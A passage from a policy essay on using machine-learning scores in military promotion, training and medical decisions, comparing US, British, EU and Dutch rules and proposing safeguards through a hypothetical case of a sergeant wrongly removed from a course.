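Using software to remove officers before the board meets goes further than using it to summarize their records. Under Title 10, board members must certify that they carefully considered the record of every officer whose name they received. If software had removed 400 of 1,000 names and nobody had opened those files, the members could not honestly sign. This is probably why, according to Task & Purpose, AutoCSL developer Malejko said the Army needs additional authority from Congress. The certification rule does not cover enlisted boards or the selection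 of battalion commanders, where the Army has used algorithms first.

Perez reports in MeriTalk that the Army plans to ask Congress for that authority if its enlisted pilot succeeds. Congress could then require the checks that the Army has so far been free to design for itself. Congressional committees have already proposed rules for cases where people hold up promotions. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* describes proposals that would make the Pentagon notify Congress of delays and would limit how long the defence secretary can withhold a promotion.

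Secrecy makes it harder to challenge a score. Officers can check their files before the board meets and can appeal if they are passed over, but they cannot read the board's report. A special selection board can reconsider an officer if the first board made a material error or lacked important information. To show that a score misled the board, the officer would first have to know that the score existed. The services could solve this by adding the score and its inputs to the file that officers already check, while keeping the board's discussion secret.

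More chances at promotion would help only with errors that don't repeat from one board to the next. The U.S. Army's *Army launches ‘adaptive promotion model’ pilot for officers* describes a trial that gives medical and dental officers up to five opportunities at each grade. If every board had an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good officer, about one good officer in 3,000 would be rejected all five times. But if a model scores an officer's file too low one year, it will probably do so again the next, so the same error could block the officer all five times.

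### Four invented cases and a safety test

Gelder and colleagues use four fictional cases to examine which uses of machine learning need the most care. In the least worrying case, the Air Force predicts how many reservists will leave each specialty so that it can plan training places. The model uses personal data, but managers see only totals, so the main risk to individuals is a data leak.

Another case shows that even an offer can feel like surveillance. An Army captain who has told only her parents that she plans to leave receives an email offering a bonus and a funded master's degree for five more years of service. The Army sent it because a model predicted that she would leave. She can refuse without penalty, but she wonders how the Army knew. Gelder and colleagues write that explicitly predicting when a woman will become pregnant, in order to predict whether she will stay, is arguably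 a violation of privacy. They are less sure whether a model should be allowed to learn the same pattern implicitly.

In the promotion case, a board sees several predictions for each captain, such as the chance of later qualifying for command. Gelder and colleagues suggest holding these back until members have read the files, or showing them only for borderline candidates. They also propose a second model that the board never sees. The service secretary's staff would compare its predictions with the board's choices and look into large differences. Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that both models could be wrong in the same way.

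The last case, which uses invented figures, concerns Marine special operations. Recruiters approach Marines whom a model gives at least a 75% chance of completing selection and training, along with some other promising candidates. The completion rate for enlisted Marines rises from 20% to 45%, and leaders consider letting the highest scorers skip the first stage. Given these figures, they should be cautious. If the model's probabilities were accurate, candidates above the 75% line could have made up at most 60% of the class. If they made up more, the model overestimated their chances, and letting people skip a stage based on its scores would be reckless.

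RAND's framework addresses such concerns by requiring a system to pass a test before use. Schulker and colleagues define a safe system as accurate, fair and explainable, and recommend that the Air Force publish acceptable limits for each class of use. It could then expand a system's role by giving it more influence over minor decisions or a little influence over more important ones. RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management* describes trying the framework on systems for promotion and education boards.

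Publishing limits in advance is the most useful part, because a service that sets the standard after seeing the results can always choose one it passes. The limits also have to apply to each branch and group separately, because AutoCSL could have met a strict limit on overall accuracy even in the year it missed the intelligence officers.

Gelder and colleagues suggest a good test for groups whose opportunities have changed, such as women in combat jobs. Developers would train three versions of the same model, on data ending five years ago, two years ago and today, then score the same women with each. If the predictions rise steadily, the latest version is still learning from a period when the jobs were closed to women, and its scores are probably too low.

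### Britain's rules

Britain has one policy for all military AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers decision-support tools and gives human-resources software built on large language models as an example. Its definition of AI includes methods as simple as linear regression and random forests, so the policy would cover a British version of AutoCSL. It does not cover low-risk uses of ordinary office software.

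Teams must assess how a system could affect people, check it for unwanted bias and make sure humans remain accountable for its effects. The assessed risk determines who approves the system. The organisation that runs it can approve minor and moderate risks, while major ones need department-level oversight. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. If a system may affect people's well-being, they must also have clearly signposted ways to seek redress.

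The policy offers less to someone who wants to know why the software gave them their score. The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a machine learning system reached an individual decision, and relies on testing to show that the system works overall. This is reasonable for a sonar classifier, but it doesn't help a soldier who has lost a place on a course, because a model that is right about 90% of soldiers may be wrong about that one.

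Each major defence organisation also names a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that it has proper procedures and submits an annual statement. By October 2025, 17 organisations had one, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers are responsible for the organisation's procedures and do not test or certify systems, so someone else has to answer for a decision about an individual soldier.

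The ministry described its implementation as "at a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority said they weren't yet using AI. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes further ministry guidance on how developers and users should prove they meet the policy. This emphasis on evidence is welcome because JSP 936 describes many of its requirements as an aim rather than current practice.

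British data protection law applies to the armed forces but exempts the Ministry of Defence from many duties where defence requires it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general limits on fully automated decisions while keeping tighter ones for health data. People affected by such decisions can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

### The AI Act's military exclusion and the Netherlands

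The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules, including requirements for logging and human oversight, for software that employers use to select, promote or monitor staff. The act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a readiness model that a company builds only for an army doesn't have to meet these rules. If the company also sells the model to civilian employers, the civilian product has to comply, but the army's own use remains outside the act.

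The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, does not cover national defence either, but member states can extend it. The Dutch implementing act applies the same rules to the country's armed forces, unless the defence minister suspends the rules for a deployment. The minister must then inform the data protection authority as soon as possible.

At home, the Dutch forces must have a specific purpose for collecting data, delete it when they no longer need it and give health data extra protection. Service members can see and correct their data. They also have a qualified right not to face significant decisions made by software alone.

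In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on when a decision is based on automated processing alone. A German agency had calculated credit scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, if a commander removes everyone with a red score, signing the form does not make the decision human. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to their data, and that a bare formula is not enough. Both cases were civilian, but Dutch courts would have good reason to follow them because Dutch law applies the same rules to the armed forces.

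A Dutch soldier in training thus has a stronger right to an explanation than JSP 936 provides or American law clearly guarantees. The soldier can lose that right on deployment, when a readiness score may matter most.

### A sergeant loses her place

Suppose an American sergeant is on a ten-week course that she needs for promotion. The school's software combines data from a ring she wears, fitness tests and earlier injuries into a score out of 100. On day 15 she scores 31, below the school's minimum of 40, and the commander sends her home. She appeals, and the outcome will depend on what five people or organisations wrote down.

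| Who | What they must record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model version, every update and test results for similar soldiers | Whether the same data still produce a score of 31 |
| Data owner | The original readings, any gaps or corrections, and who looked at them | Whether the data were hers and complete |
| Medical officer | The examination, any duty limits and exactly what the commander was told | Whether there was a medical reason to remove her |
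| Commander | A view formed before seeing the score, the final decision and the reasons for it | Whether the score changed the decision |
| Appeal body | Its findings, the remedy and everyone it told to correct their records | Whether the mistake is gone everywhere |

The data owner's log shows that her ring recorded nothing on two nights because its battery had failed. The developer's log shows that an update the week before had started to count missing nights as nights without sleep. When the developer leaves those nights out and runs the same version again, her score is 58.

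This proves that the score was wrong. The score also changed the decision. On the morning of day 15, before opening the dashboard, the commander wrote in a first note that she was behind in land navigation but improving and should stay. The medical officer had examined her and found no reason to limit her duties. The commander therefore cannot justify the decision by saying that she was failing land navigation anyway.

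Correcting the number to 58 would not give her the place back, so the appeal body would have to offer her a place on the next course, remove the failure from her file and make up for any delay to her promotion. It should also tell the developer to correct her entry in the training data, because otherwise the model will learn to predict that soldiers like her fail the course.

Existing American remedies cover only parts of this. Under the Privacy Act she can ask for wrong facts to be corrected, but courts generally don't let people use the act to challenge a judgement, and the school might argue that a score is one. She can complain about her commander to a more senior officer under Article 138 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The Army Board for Correction of Military Records can change her file, but she must normally apply within three years of discovering the error. The board can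 take a year to decide, and several more courses may have started by then.

### Which safeguards are worth having

Validation should come first, because no appeal system could correct all the errors of a model that is usually wrong. The service should test the model on its own people without showing anyone the scores. A single battalion can give a useful first result. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 60 injured soldiers, which means following 600 people if 10% get hurt. Checking that the model works equally well for women, or for each specialty, requires following far more people. The service would need to repeat the test after major updates, like the one that affected the sergeant.

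Limits on how data is used and how long it is kept protect soldiers from new uses and leaks, but they can conflict with the right to appeal. If the school deletes ring data after 90 days and the sergeant appeals after 120, nobody can recalculate her score. Keeping everyone's readings for three years would solve this but create a much larger target for hackers. It would be better to delete routine readings quickly but keep any used in a decision to remove, reject or restrict someone, at least until the time for appeal has passed.

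Medical gatekeeping is the best protection against acting on a false alarm about someone's health. A medical officer can examine the soldier, which can reveal things a score doesn't show, and then tell the commander only what the soldier can and can't do. This works only if there are few enough alerts for the officer to examine each soldier. A medical officer who receives 156 names from one battalion will start approving the software's alerts without examining anyone. Medical officers also belong to the command they advise, so they need written protection when they disagree with it.

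Override logs are simple to keep but easy to misread. Suppose leaders see a score before each of 200 decisions and depart from it in ten. They appear to follow it 95% of the time, but that might only mean the score is usually right. If they had also recorded their own view before seeing the score, the log might show that they already agreed with it in 150 cases. They would then have followed the score over their own view in 40 of the 50 disagreements, or 80%. Those 40 cases are the ones to audit, because in them the software changed the decision.

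People whom software screens out need a different check, since they may never learn that it considered them. A board should read a random sample of rejected files without knowing the scores. The service should also notify everyone rejected that it used software, and explain which data it used, what most affected the result and how to appeal. Some people will use this information to game their next score. That is acceptable for promotion decisions, because people could otherwise lose years to a mistake they had no way to find.

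Naming a responsible officer helps only if that officer can change the result. It would be better to name both an officer responsible for the tool, with the power to switch it off, and the commander, who would be responsible for each decision. Gelder and colleagues also want independent reviewers with access to the code and data. However, they warn that reviewers may block useful systems if they are blamed for harm but get no credit for benefits, and that the people who commissioned a system may feel that formal approval relieves them of responsibility.

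### Blame for following a score and for ignoring one

A commander can err by removing a healthy soldier because of a misleading score, or by keeping an injured one in training despite a valid warning. Under a 1950 Supreme Court ruling, American service members generally can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service, so the commander mostly risks an investigation, a reprimand or losing the job. Keeping an injured soldier in training is the riskier mistake for the commander, because an injury prompts an investigation and the loss of a place on a course usually doesn't.

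Suppose 31 of every 100 flagged soldiers would get hurt in training, as in the battalion example. If commanders keep 100 of them in training, investigators who open a file only after an injury will review 31 decisions, and each will look like an ignored warning. They will not review the decisions to keep the 69 soldiers who finished unharmed. If commanders remove all 100 instead, nobody gets hurt on the course and nobody investigates, although 69 soldiers have lost their places unnecessarily. After a few injury investigations, any sensible commander will remove every flagged soldier.

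Investigators should judge a commander by what the commander knew and did at the time. A commander who saw a red score, sent the soldier to a medic and recorded why the soldier could continue acted responsibly, even if the soldier later broke a leg, but one who never opened the alert did not. The same standard should apply to a commander who followed the score. A red score alone is a poor reason to end someone's course if the commander had time to ask for an examination and didn't.

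Auditors would also have to review a random sample of removals that nobody complained about. Otherwise commanders would still run less risk by removing people than by keeping them.

Developers and headquarters should answer for errors that a commander couldn't have detected. The sergeant's commander could not have known that an update had changed how the software treated nights with missing data. The contract should require the developer to report such changes and keep old versions, because a company that charges for new software has little reason to preserve the old.

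### Is there time for this in war?

Officers can reasonably object that such safeguards are practical only in peacetime. A commander under fire can't wait for a medical opinion while medical officers are treating casualties, and a force that spends months validating software may face an enemy that doesn't. The British Army told the Ministry of Defence that governance of AI "should not be overly bureaucratic", and JSP 936 allows trade-offs with operational effectiveness as long as a senior officer makes sure that someone identifies and manages the risks.

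The objection doesn't apply to most career decisions, such as choosing next year's battalion commanders, because they don't have to be made within the hour. AutoCSL saved up to eight weeks, so the Army could spend several days reading a sample of rejected files and still finish far sooner than before.

For urgent decisions, the commander could act first and explain later. At 30 seconds each, logging red scores for six soldiers in a company one morning would take three minutes. Any restriction based on a score could lapse after 72 hours unless a medic or the commander renewed it, so that a hasty decision wouldn't become permanent through neglect. Ukraine's drone units film their strikes to earn points, which shows that a force at war can keep records when it has a reason to.

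The forces have to validate a tool before a war. A tool still untested when a war starts should at most prompt a sergeant to check on a soldier. If the medics are too busy to check red scores and the network is too unreliable to log them, the commander should stop using the scores to restrict anyone and rely on what the sergeants see.
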